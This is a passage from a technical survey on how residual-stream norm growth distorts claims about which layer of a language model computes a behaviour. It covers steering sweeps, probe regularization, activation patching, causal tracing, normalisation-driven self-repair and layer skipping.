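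Norm growth alone can't explain some differences between layers. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Cho and colleagues found that steering Gemma 2 2B worked best at different layers for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The norm profile should be nearly the same for both.

### An apparent boundary in Gemma 2

*Look Before You Steer* shows that a fixed set of coefficients can create an apparent limit on how deep in a model steering works. For each of many sparse-autoencoder features related to refusal, the paper reports the smallest coefficient tested that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The tests used the same eight coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, 12% of the features missed this target at layer 20 and 27% missed it at layer 22. At layer 24, the text was too incoherent to give a usable result. In Gemma 2 9B, the share that failed rose from 3% at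 layer 20 to 46% at layer 36.

The paper attributes the collapse at layer 24 to the jump in scale from about 75 to 188, although the results alone could suggest that refusal features stop being steerable near the output. It recommends choosing the coefficients separately for each layer. It also reports that the features that failed at layer 36 did change the refusal rate at a coefficient of −20.

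If that scale is the norm, as the paper states, and each coefficient is multiplied by it, the edits at both layers were equally strong relative to the norm. The smallest edit was 25% of the norm, so weaker edits might still have worked at layer 24.

But the figures look too small to be norms. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports a mean norm of 772 at layer 20 of the same model, though its average includes the first token. Gupta and Shenk's norms for Gemma 2 2B are lower but already start at about 90. The figures may instead be typical maximum activations of the features, the unit Templeton and colleagues used. In that case, the added vectors became 2.5 times as long over two layers while the norm probably grew much less, and the collapse happened because the vectors were too large relative to the norm. Either way, the boundary depends on the chosen coefficients and isn't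 evidence that refusal resides before layer 24.

### A control at a late layer

Unequal doses can also weaken a control experiment. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied why language models accept invented drug names with familiar endings, such as "dimicillin". For each layer of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they trained a direction so that swapping the component along it between two invented names would also swap the model's answers about whether the drugs exist. The swap worked best at layers 7 to 10, and its effect collapsed after layer 17.

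They then steered with these directions. At layer 8, coefficients of 5 and −5 reversed 84% of the answers that had clearly accepted a drug and 76% of those that had clearly rejected one. The direction from layer 23 had almost no effect, which they take as confirmation that the layer matters.

The paper does not mention adjusting the coefficient for the norm. If the norm grew by 6% per layer, a coefficient of 5 at layer 23 would have the same relative strength as about 2.1 at layer 8. At 17% per layer, it would match a coefficient of about 0.5. The weak result at layer 23 could therefore be partly due to weaker steering relative to the norm.

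Their conclusion about layers probably holds anyway, because the size of the swap's edit follows the layer's scale. The swap uses no coefficient and replaces a component with its value from another example at the same layer. But it changes only the last token of the drug name. When Mo and colleagues copied whole activations between prompts, this token mattered most in the early layers and the final token of the prompt mattered most later. By layer 17, the information has probably reached other tokens, where later layers may still use it.

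### Depth preferences at equal relative strength

Raj provides the best evidence that some depth preferences remain after correcting for dose. Raj steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The score was the probability that the model chose an answer showing the behaviour over one that didn't.

| Model | Best layers for the seven behaviours | Fractional depth |
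|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

Raj chose these layers with raw coefficients. An initial scan compared coefficients of 1 and −1 at every layer, and a finer search then tried eight non-zero coefficients between −2 and 2 at the nine layers around the best one. A coefficient of 1 added a vector as long as the average class gap at that layer, which can be a different fraction of the norm at each layer. This affects the finer search less because it compares each layer's best results over several strengths, but that search covers only the layers near the best one from the initial scan.

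Norm growth may not explain the later peak in Qwen2.5. Dang and Ngo found that this model's norm is fairly stable in the middle layers. If layers 17 to 19 are among them, the doses there could be very unequal only if the class gap changed.

Within each model, the effects of steering on behaviours as different as refusal and hallucination peak within four layers of one another. If a peak showed where a behaviour resides, all seven behaviours would reside in almost the same place. Their tests also share a format, so the peaks may partly mark the layers where a model chooses between two answers. Raj's open-ended tests give some reason to suspect this. On a scale from 0 to 4, the unsteered models scored 1.86 for hallucination, and steering in either direction raised the score to about 2.08.

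In a separate experiment, Raj kept the relative strength equal by making the added vector always 20% as long as the typical norm, enough to turn a stream orthogonal to it by about 11°. Raj added the vector for one behaviour at seven depths between 0.25 and 0.75 and measured the change in another behaviour. The absolute change in probability, averaged over the four models and all 42 ordered pairs of behaviours, was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

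Unequal relative strength is unlikely to explain such a sharp peak. However, this experiment measured side effects on other behaviours, not the intended effect, and it used only one strength, which may suit some depths better than others. The average could also hide a later peak in Qwen2.5, because the other three models had their best layers near 0.42. Finally, Raj defines the typical norm as a mean, and if that mean included first tokens with massive activations, the early layers were steered more strongly than the stated 20%.

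Raj also tested whether any edit of similar size would have worked. The selection procedure had produced 109 different non-zero settings of vector, layer and coefficient. At these settings, the steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new examples. Raj compared each with 20 directions of three kinds.

| Control direction | What it matches | Average gain, lowest and highest model | Settings where the real vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
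|---|---|---|---|
| Random | the vector's length | −0.1 to 0.4 points | 96% |
| Computed from shuffled labels | the length and the training examples | −1.1 to 0.9 points | 72% |
| Random, with adjusted strength | the change in next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts | 0.0 to 1.4 points | 84% |

Vectors made from shuffled labels are a harder control to beat than their low average effect suggests, because some of them steer quite well by accident. Each is the average of the same pair differences with random signs, so it is as likely to point against the behaviour as toward it, and the average effect is near zero. But after rescaling to full length, a typical shuffled vector can overlap with the real one about as much as a single pair's difference does.

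These controls are good evidence that the direction matters at the chosen layers. They don't show that those layers are special, because Raj didn't run the controls at any others. The real vector might beat random directions just as clearly at layer 25.

### What an equal fraction leaves unequal

Even at the same relative strength, an early edit passes through more of the model than a late one. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. They steered emotion in three models that accept text, sound and images, using vectors with 12% of the residual stream norm. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on sound or images worked best on text at layer 27, the last layer. Steering toward joy at that layer raised a separate classifier's probability for joy by only 0.021, while steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.549.

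Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold causal gap between the best layer for reading and the best region for steering. The comparison is between four edits in the steering region and one at the reading layer. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27. With 30 prompts, the 95% intervals for these two layers overlap (−0.004 to 0.313 at layer 18 and −0.078 to 0.128 at layer 27). An edit at the last layer has only its direct effect on the output, so a weak result there is expected regardless of where the model computes emotion.

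They also call the best steering depth an architectural invariant, because it fell between 0.48 and 0.74 in all three models. Three depths picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about 17% of the time. Most of the best layers Raj found in Llama and Mistral models are outside this band.

### How good the vector is

A sweep compares vectors as well as layers, since researchers normally compute a new vector at each layer. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested whether a measure of class separation could predict the best layer. They project the training activations onto the line through the two class means and compute

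d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projections for examples with and without the behaviour, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the means are 10 and 4 and both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 3. Multiplying every activation by 5 multiplies the means and the standard deviations by 5 and leaves d′ at 3. Norm growth by itself therefore can't create a peak in d′.

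One study steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B toward five behaviours in multiple-choice questions. A full search tried five coefficients at each layer from 10 to 31, or 110 settings for each behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83% of the improvement found by the full search. Searching the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 settings and recovered 97%. In open-ended text, these three layers recovered a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the vector.

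The method sometimes failed. For hallucination in Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 32% to 76% at the three highest layers, but the full search reached 96%. The multiple-choice tests had only 50 examples per behaviour, so one answer changes accuracy by two percentage points.

One explanation for the general success is that better separation gives a better vector. Suppose each class has N training examples, and the activations in a class vary equally and independently along all n coordinates. If d′ is the true separation, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly

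1 / √(1 + 2n / (N d′²))

With 4,096 coordinates and 300 examples per class, the cosine is about 0.36 when d′ is 2 and 0.75 when d′ is 6. An edit of the same length would move the stream about half as far along the true direction at the layer where d′ is 2 as at the layer where d′ is 6. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, and pairing the examples removes some of the noise, so the actual difference is probably smaller.

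Edit strength is another possible explanation. Hundia and colleagues used unnormalised vectors, so a coefficient of 1 added one class gap. If the spread within a class is a fixed proportion of the norm, d′ is proportional to the gap divided by the norm, which is the relative strength of that edit. The layers with the highest d′ would then receive the strongest edits relative to the norm. Testing coefficients up to 10 at every layer reduces this problem but does not fully remove it.

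The model may instead represent the behaviour most clearly at the layers where steering works best, which is how people usually interpret a sweep. More training examples would help distinguish this explanation from estimation error. If steering at a layer works badly only because its vector is noisy, it should catch up with steering at the better layers as the training set grows.

Using the same vector at every layer doesn't solve the problem. Dang and Ngo projected harmful and harmless prompts onto one direction throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two classes overlapped in the early layers, separated in the middle and moved somewhat closer together towards the end. The early overlap could mean that the model hasn't yet distinguished the prompts, or that it represents the difference along another direction in those layers.

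### Steering away from the place of computation

The best layer for steering can come before or after the layers where a behaviour is easiest to read. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared these layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best five-layer block for steering |
|---|---|---|
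| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

Each edit was the size of one class gap, so the relative strengths may have differed across layers. But the design of the test may matter more. Bajwa and Poesio edited only the transcript's tokens and measured the model's answer to a question about the transcript at a later token. Attention has to carry the change to that token, and an early edit leaves more layers to do so. The design would therefore favour early layers even if the model computed all three behaviours late.

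In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) instead found that the best layers for steering were near the output. Billa applied the final normalisation and output matrix to activations at earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to measure how often the correct next word already scored highest. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, it never did on any of five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and geography, and steering there had no effect. Yet a small trained network could recover the correct word from that layer more than 70% of the time. Steering worked only in late layers, where the logit lens began to succeed. Across the five tasks and 26 layers, the correlation between logit-lens accuracy and steering effect was 0.78, or 0.51 after controlling for depth.

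So the model had information about the answer well before a difference-in-means vector could change that answer. Billa measured the change in the probability of a single word, which favours layers where the vector already points toward that word at the output. Billa also added the unnormalised class difference at each layer, so the late layers received stronger edits if this difference grows faster than the norm.

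Billa also reports that steering works worse at layers where small random perturbations change the output more, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.99. Norm growth may explain part of this. Each perturbation's norm is 1% of the residual stream's norm, but the sensitivity measure divides the change in the output by the perturbation's norm. If a 1% perturbation had the same effect at every layer, the measured sensitivity would still fall as the stream's norm grew.

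Steering can also fail entirely at a layer where probes read the behaviour well. In the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, the single-layer edit that faded was made at a layer where their probes worked nearly as well as anywhere. The same problem arises when editing a model's weights to change a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers where tracing locates a fact don't indicate which layer is best to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the two agreed closely in one model, with a correlation of 0.98, but much less in another, with a correlation of 0.33, so each model and method needs its own test.

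### A better sweep

To compare layers fairly, a sweep has to vary the steering strength at each one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* varies the strength within a single layer, setting the range of coefficients from the measured norm. It tests positive and negative values, and compares single features with groups of features and random directions.

Testing a feature at only one steering coefficient can be misleading. The experimenters had labelled one feature as a feature for disclaimers such as "as an AI", based on the texts that activated it most. Qwen3-1.7B gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its own nature. The rate fell to 3.1% at a coefficient of −1,000 and to zero at +1,000. The feature would therefore appear to promote disclaimers if tested only at −1,000, and to suppress them if tested only at +1,000.

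The same study found that common checks for broken text can miss serious damage. At +500, a check for very short answers and repeated words flagged nothing, but only 12 of 96 answers passed a stricter test for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary. Comparing results with those from random directions is another safeguard. Suppressing three related features together filled the answer with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 cases, while random edits that distorted the stream by about the same amount did so in only 6 of 2,400.

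The same approach can be extended across layers. The table below shows four layers of an invented 32-layer model. The researcher first measures the median norm on the kind of tokens that the edit will change, leaving out the first token, and then tests the same fractions of the norm at each layer. The last four columns give the increase in the behaviour, in percentage points.

| Layer | Median norm | Class gap | 5% of norm | 10% | 20% | 40% |
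|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 12 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 18 | 9 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 19 | 10 |
| 28 | 100 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

In an ordinary sweep, a vector of length 4 would equal 40% of the residual stream norm at layer 4, 20% at layer 12, 10% at layer 20 and 4% at layer 28. The effect would peak at layer 12, with an increase of 18 points, compared with 12 points at layer 20. A vector of length 8 would equal 40% of the norm at layer 12 and 20% at layer 20, and the increases would be 9 points at layer 12 and 19 points at layer 20. Changing the coefficient would therefore move the apparent location of the behaviour from layer 12 to layer 20. The full curves show that the two layers respond almost equally well.

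At every layer and strength, the researcher should also test several random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If the random vectors raised the behaviour by 6 points at layer 12 and had no effect at layer 20, much of the effect at layer 12 would not be specific to the steering vector. The researcher should also measure damage to the text for each curve, because incoherent answers that count as the behaviour can make a layer look more effective than it is.

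The choice of settings and the final comparison should use different prompts. The best of several noisy results is usually too high, and this bias favours layers whose results vary most. Raj's settings held up well on new data, with an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 12.5 on the data used for selection. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* is stricter and uses different concepts for selection and testing.

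Reporting a single best layer often implies more precision than the data support. With 200 prompts per setting, the difference between two layers can have a standard error of up to about 5 points, so the one-point difference between layers 12 and 20 is not evidence that either is better. Researchers can resample the test prompts many times and report how often each layer performs best.

The researcher can check the quality of the vectors by computing d′ at each layer and repeating the sweep with vectors built from half of the training examples. If the result at layer 4 is much worse with half the data, the layer's low score probably reflects a poor vector. Skipping layers with low d′ is sensible when the aim is only to find a good setting, but a researcher mapping a behaviour needs those layers to test whether steering works better where d′ is higher.

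The researcher should publish both the raw coefficient and the relative strength. At layer 20, for instance, the best edit is a unit vector with a coefficient of 8, which is 20% of the median norm and 0.8 of the class gap. At layer 12, the best coefficient is 4, which is 20% of the median norm and equal to the class gap. These results would support the claim that the model is easier to steer at layers 12 and 20 than at layers 4 and 28. The researcher would have to remove the direction at layer 12 to show that the model depends on it there, and replace the outputs of that layer's sublayers to show that layer 12 computes it.

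## Depth claims from probes, patching and layer skipping

Norm growth distorts steering sweeps through the steering coefficient, which probes, activation patching and layer skipping don't need. It can still affect the penalty on a probe's weights, the final normalisation after a component is removed, and any measure that divides a layer's update by the norm of the stream. Copying a whole activation between two runs at the same layer avoids the problem, but other doubts remain about where a model computes something.

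### Probes and the weight penalty

A linear probe predicts a property from an activation h as w · h + b, where training sets the weights w and the constant b. With thousands of coordinates, a probe can easily fit accidents of its training examples, so researchers usually penalise large weights. Ridge regression, for example, minimises

average of (w · h + b − y)² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the correct value and λ is the strength of the penalty.

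If every activation becomes c times as long, a probe with weights w/c makes the same predictions, but its penalty is c² times smaller. Suppose a probe uses a single coordinate with a variance of 1. With a penalty strength of λ = 1, the penalty halves the probe's slope. At a layer where the coordinate is ten times as large, its variance is 100 and the slope keeps 100/101 of its unpenalised value, so the same λ has almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the norm grows 136-fold, so a fixed λ would be about 18,500 times weaker after the last layer than after the first if the differences between texts grow as fast as the norm.

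Probe accuracy can therefore rise across layers because the regularization penalty was too strong for the early probes, or fall because the late probes overfitted. Neither trend would mean that the model represents the property better at one depth than another.

One remedy is to scale the penalty with the activations. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, trained probes at 37 points in Qwen3-4B-Instruct to recover how often a token had occurred in a sequence of 256. They set

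λ = λ_rel × (the variance along the direction in which the activations vary most)

Scaling every activation by a factor c multiplies this variance by c², which cancels the scaling's effect on the penalty. They then chose λ_rel and the layer together on validation prompts. The best probe used the first layer's output and gave the exact count for 67% of new prompts.

Probe accuracy at that layer depends on the penalty. Probes needed weights with a norm of about 1,200 to reach 50% accuracy and about 1,540 to reach 60%, because neighbouring counts have very similar activations. A strong penalty prevents weights this large, but removing the penalty lowered accuracy to 63%. Tuning λ_rel at each layer is still safer than sharing one value, since the largest variance may come from a few coordinates unrelated to the property.

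Another remedy is to standardise the activations, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes doing this for a separate probe at each of 36 layers, using means and standard deviations from the training examples only. Anyone who then uses a probe's weights as a steering direction has to divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, to convert the direction from the standardised space back to the residual stream.

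Varying the probe's penalty is the simplest way to check whether it, combined with changing activation size, explains the shape of an existing accuracy curve. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a sudden rise in probe accuracy between layers 8 and 9 of TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. The rise stayed between 0.29 and 0.32 across a 10,000-fold range of penalties. Because the penalty's effect depends on the square of activation size, this range corresponds to a 100-fold difference in size, so the penalty is very unlikely to explain the rise.

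Larger activations can also make late layers look more robust when researchers test a trained probe by adding noise. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much noise it took to bring the accuracy of probes for moral language in OLMo 2 1B below 60%. Late layers tolerated about 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times as large. When the noise was scaled to each layer's root mean square activation, the ratio fell to about 2, which is smaller than the roughly threefold step between the noise levels tested.

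### Patching with real activations

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) gives an example with two prompts, one asking for Angela Merkel's mother tongue and the other for Bill Gates's. If a researcher copies the layer 5 activation at Merkel's name into the same place in the Gates prompt and the answer changes from "English" to "German", that activation carried enough information to determine the answer. The copied activation already has the norm that layer 5 normally produces, so the researcher doesn't have to choose how strong to make the intervention.

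Norm growth also matters when a researcher copies only a sublayer's output, because the effect of that output depends on its norm relative to the stream's. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* restores the outputs of several neighbouring layers together, on the grounds that a single layer contributes too little to have much effect. A flat curve from copying single sublayer outputs may therefore mean only that each output is small relative to the stream.

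Copying an activation into a different layer also reintroduces the scale problem. At Llama-3.1-8B's average growth of 17% per layer, an activation that skips five layers has less than half the norm the receiving layer usually gets. This doesn't affect the layer's normalised input, but the layer adds its update to a shorter vector, so the update changes the vector's direction more than usual.

Many claims about where models store facts come from causal tracing, a method Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They added random noise to the embeddings of the words naming the subject, then restored one activation, or a few neighbouring ones, from the run without noise. In an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" as the city of the Space Needle from 0.92 to 0.001. The tracing effect at a layer is the increase in the correct answer's probability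 when that layer's activation is restored, often given as a fraction of the drop caused by the noise.

Researchers choose the strength of the noise, much as they choose a steering coefficient. But they add the noise at the embeddings, and it is the same whichever layer they restore, so norm growth doesn't make it stronger for some layers than others. Using the same strength across models could distort comparisons if their embeddings differ in size. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* deals with this by setting the strength to three times the standard deviation of each model's subject embeddings. Swapping in a second real prompt instead of adding noise removes the need to choose a strength and avoids activations that no text would produce.

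### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLP layers to edit when changing a fact in a model's weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, the default for Meng and colleagues' method, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

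These percentages make tracing look slightly worse than it is. The editing method scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably came from failures at that layer, and there was little else for tracing to predict. The comparison across several editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, is more convincing. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

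In the paper's interpretation, tracing finds where activations carry a fact, while an edit can succeed at any layer from which it can override that information. This seems right and also applies to steering.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, argue that even a very successful edit is little evidence of location. They used probes to pick the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Adding difference-in-means vectors at those heads made answers more truthful, while adding them at random heads often did nothing. This would normally count as good evidence that the 16 heads are special.

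But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones. For five of 24 heads picked at random, editing that head alone was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The original contrast came from differences in the quality of the vectors at each location, and such differences can also distort a layer sweep.

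Location was also an unreliable guide to editing in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which compares fine-tuning all layers of a model with fine-tuning only the band that had the largest causal effect on an agent's mistakes. In the Qwen model, this band was layers 24 to 31, which reduced the trainable parameters from 15 million to 3.3 million. Results across five model families were mixed. The researchers had predicted in advance that the depth of the causal peak would show where the restricted version worked, but it did not.

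### Redundancy and timing

Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation for the mismatch. They looked for the layers that must process a name before the model can state a fact about the person. To test a set of layers, they replaced the activations in all the other layers with activations from a prompt about someone else. One layer was usually not enough. The typical path used about five layers in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Qwen3-8B, often with gaps between them. An edit may work at any of these necessary layers.

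They also found a second path for about 80% of the facts. The table gives the average layer at which each kind of path ended. In the last column, the skipped layers received a copy of the current activation instead of an activation from the other prompt.

| Model | First path | Alternative path | Alternative path, no conflicting activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 | 13.9 | 17.7 |
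| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 18.1 | 20.9 |

The apparent depth of the alternative computation depends partly on what the experimenter feeds into the skipped layers. Norm growth may also affect it, since these paths pass activations directly to much later layers. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the alternative paths in an ordinary run.

Redundancy makes negative results hard to interpret. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching single layers of Llama 2 13B had almost no effect at any depth. The computation might be spread over many layers, or it might happen in one place that this kind of patch missed. The paper recommends patching several consecutive layers together to tell these apart.

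An average over layers does not show how an effect is distributed among them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a mean recovery of about 0.28 for Llama models and 0.10 for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, and suggests that the effect is concentrated at a few layers in Llama and spread out in Gemma. But a mean of 0.10 could come from full recovery at a tenth of the layers or from weak recovery at all of them, and distinguishing these requires the recovery at each layer.

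A patching peak can also mark the layer at which information moves between tokens. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies how a model states its confidence in an answer, patching one token position had its largest effect at layer 25, while the effect at a second position rose sharply only after layer 30. Patching the first position gave partial recovery, and patching the second gave nearly complete recovery. A claim that confidence "is at layer 25" would therefore hold only for the first position.

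### Removing components and the final normalisation

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that some self-repair comes from the final normalisation alone. Researchers usually attribute self-repair to later layers that compensate for a removed component.

They replaced the output of one attention head with its output on unrelated text and measured the score of the correct next token. A head's direct effect is the amount its output contributes to that score without help from later layers. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. When no later component responds, the change in score is

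Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × ΔD

where ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect, and S and S′ are the factors by which the final normalisation divides the stream before and after the replacement. These factors are proportional to the norm. A head's output tends to point partly along the final stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream, and dividing by a smaller number scales up everything that remains.

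Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the score to 14.5, but rescaling raises it to 14.79, so the total drop is only 0.21. More than half of the loss seems to have been repaired, although no later layer compensated for the missing head. If S/S′ were 1.05, the score would rise above 15. Rushing and Nanda found cases where setting a head's output to zero raised the correct token's score.

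Normalisation scales up the scores of rival tokens too. If the closest rival has a score of 12 and the head doesn't affect it, the correct token's lead falls from 3 to 2.55, a loss of 0.45. Measuring the difference between the two tokens' scores therefore removes most of the apparent repair in this example.

Rushing and Nanda put the share due to normalisation at around 30%, but they describe it in two ways. In their measurements, it is about 30% of the head's direct effect, averaged over tokens after limiting each value to between 0 and 100%. In their discussion, it is up to about 30% of the self-repair. These are different quantities. If later changes repair 60% of a direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is half the repair. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. The much lower figure from Ahmad and colleagues was a share of the total change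 in a different experiment.

Norm growth affects how much normalisation repairs the loss of each component. Suppose a head's output has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the final stream and 5% of its norm. Removing that output gives an S/S′ of about 1.02, while removing an equally aligned output a quarter as long gives only 1.005. Outputs from early layers are often short compared with the final stream, so normalisation should repair less of their loss, unless removing them also changes what later layers write. Rushing and Nanda did find a substantial effect in later layers.

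The method of removal also matters. For one late attention head in Pythia-160M, the norm fell on 91% of the tokens examined when researchers replaced the head's output with output from another text, and on every token when they replaced it with zeros. They recommend either avoiding zeros or keeping the normalisation factor fixed during the removal.

Attribution methods, which divide a score among the components that produced it, fix this factor for another reason. With S held at its value in the original run, a token's score is, apart from a constant,

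score = (w · u₀ + w · u₁ + … + w · u_L) / S

where w is the token's vector in the output matrix, u₀ is the embedding and the other u's are the sublayer outputs. The contributions then add up to the score. If S changed with each removal, every contribution would also include a rescaling of all the others, and the total would no longer match.

Using the final S for every component also puts all layers on one scale, whereas the logit lens divides by the norm at the layer being examined. An update that raises a logit lens score by 1 when the norm is 10 contributes only 0.1 to the final score if the norm later reaches 100. But a contribution measured with S fixed does not predict the effect of removing the component, so it makes sense to report both the contribution and the effect of removal.

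### Skipping layers

Norm growth most directly affects depth claims that judge a layer by the length of its update relative to the residual stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured this ratio on ten maths problems from GSM8K. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. The sublayer outputs grew longer with depth, but the stream grew faster.

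The updates changed direction at about the same depth. For much of the first half of the layers, they pointed partly against the existing stream, which suggests they were erasing some of its contents. In the second half, they pointed partly along it.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects, while skipping one in the second half had small ones. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so the low values for late layers don't come from averaging away a few strong effects.

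These two findings are not independent, however, because an update that is short relative to the stream barely changes the direction that later layers receive. Skipping an orthogonal update that is 30% as long as the stream turns the next layer's input by about 17°, compared with 3° for an update of 5%. A small effect on later layers is therefore expected from the small ratio alone.

Skipping late layers affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping early ones, but it had little effect on predictions for later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the current prediction and does not compute results for later use. This conclusion is more specific than Sun and colleagues' finding that removing late layers often barely lowers exam scores, and it doesn't imply that the late layers are dispensable.

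A short update can have a large effect on token probabilities. RMSNorm scales a stream with 4,096 coordinates to length 64 before applying the gain. Suppose a late layer adds an update 2% as long as the stream, pointing along the difference between the output vectors of two candidate tokens, and that this difference has length 1. The update turns the stream by only about 1°, but it changes the gap between the tokens' scores by 0.02 × 64 = 1.28. If the two tokens were equally likely before, the favoured one becomes 3.6 times as likely as the other.

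The pattern in Llama 3.1 70B does not hold in every model. The relative contributions of late layers were more stable in Qwen3 models, especially Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-32B, the early layers contributed less than the late ones, and the model did not start combining information from earlier tokens until around layer 40.

Training also changes how a model uses its depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) studied models that start shallow and gain copies of their middle layers during training. Skipping late layers harmed these models more than it harmed a same-sized ordinary pre-norm model. On one reasoning task, predictions from the ordinary model's intermediate layers reached nearly full accuracy by layer 18, while those from the grown models kept improving to the last layer. A model trained with LayerNorm Scaling reached its best accuracy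 even earlier than the ordinary model, so limiting norm growth was evidently not enough to make the late layers contribute more.

### Evidence for a claim about depth

If layers 10 to 14 of a model work out a person's native language from their name, a probe on the name's last token should become accurate across those layers, and its accuracy should still rise there when the probe's regularization penalty changes. But the probe might detect information that the model never uses, or that attention brought from another token.

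A stronger test replaces the sublayer outputs of layers 10 to 14 at that token with their outputs for a different name. If those layers compute the language, a probe on layer 15 should predict the wrong language, and the model's answer should change. Replacing the outputs of five layers elsewhere in the model should have less effect. The copied outputs have typical norms because they come from the same layers and tokens. Comparing the scores of two candidate languages limits the effect of the final normalisation.

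If the answer doesn't change, the claim may still be partly right. To test this, the researcher can replace other groups of layers together with layers 10 to 14. If the answer changes only when the researcher also replaces layers 18 to 20, either group can supply the information. If layers 10 to 14 pass all these tests for many names and phrasings, the researcher can reasonably say that the model computes the language there.
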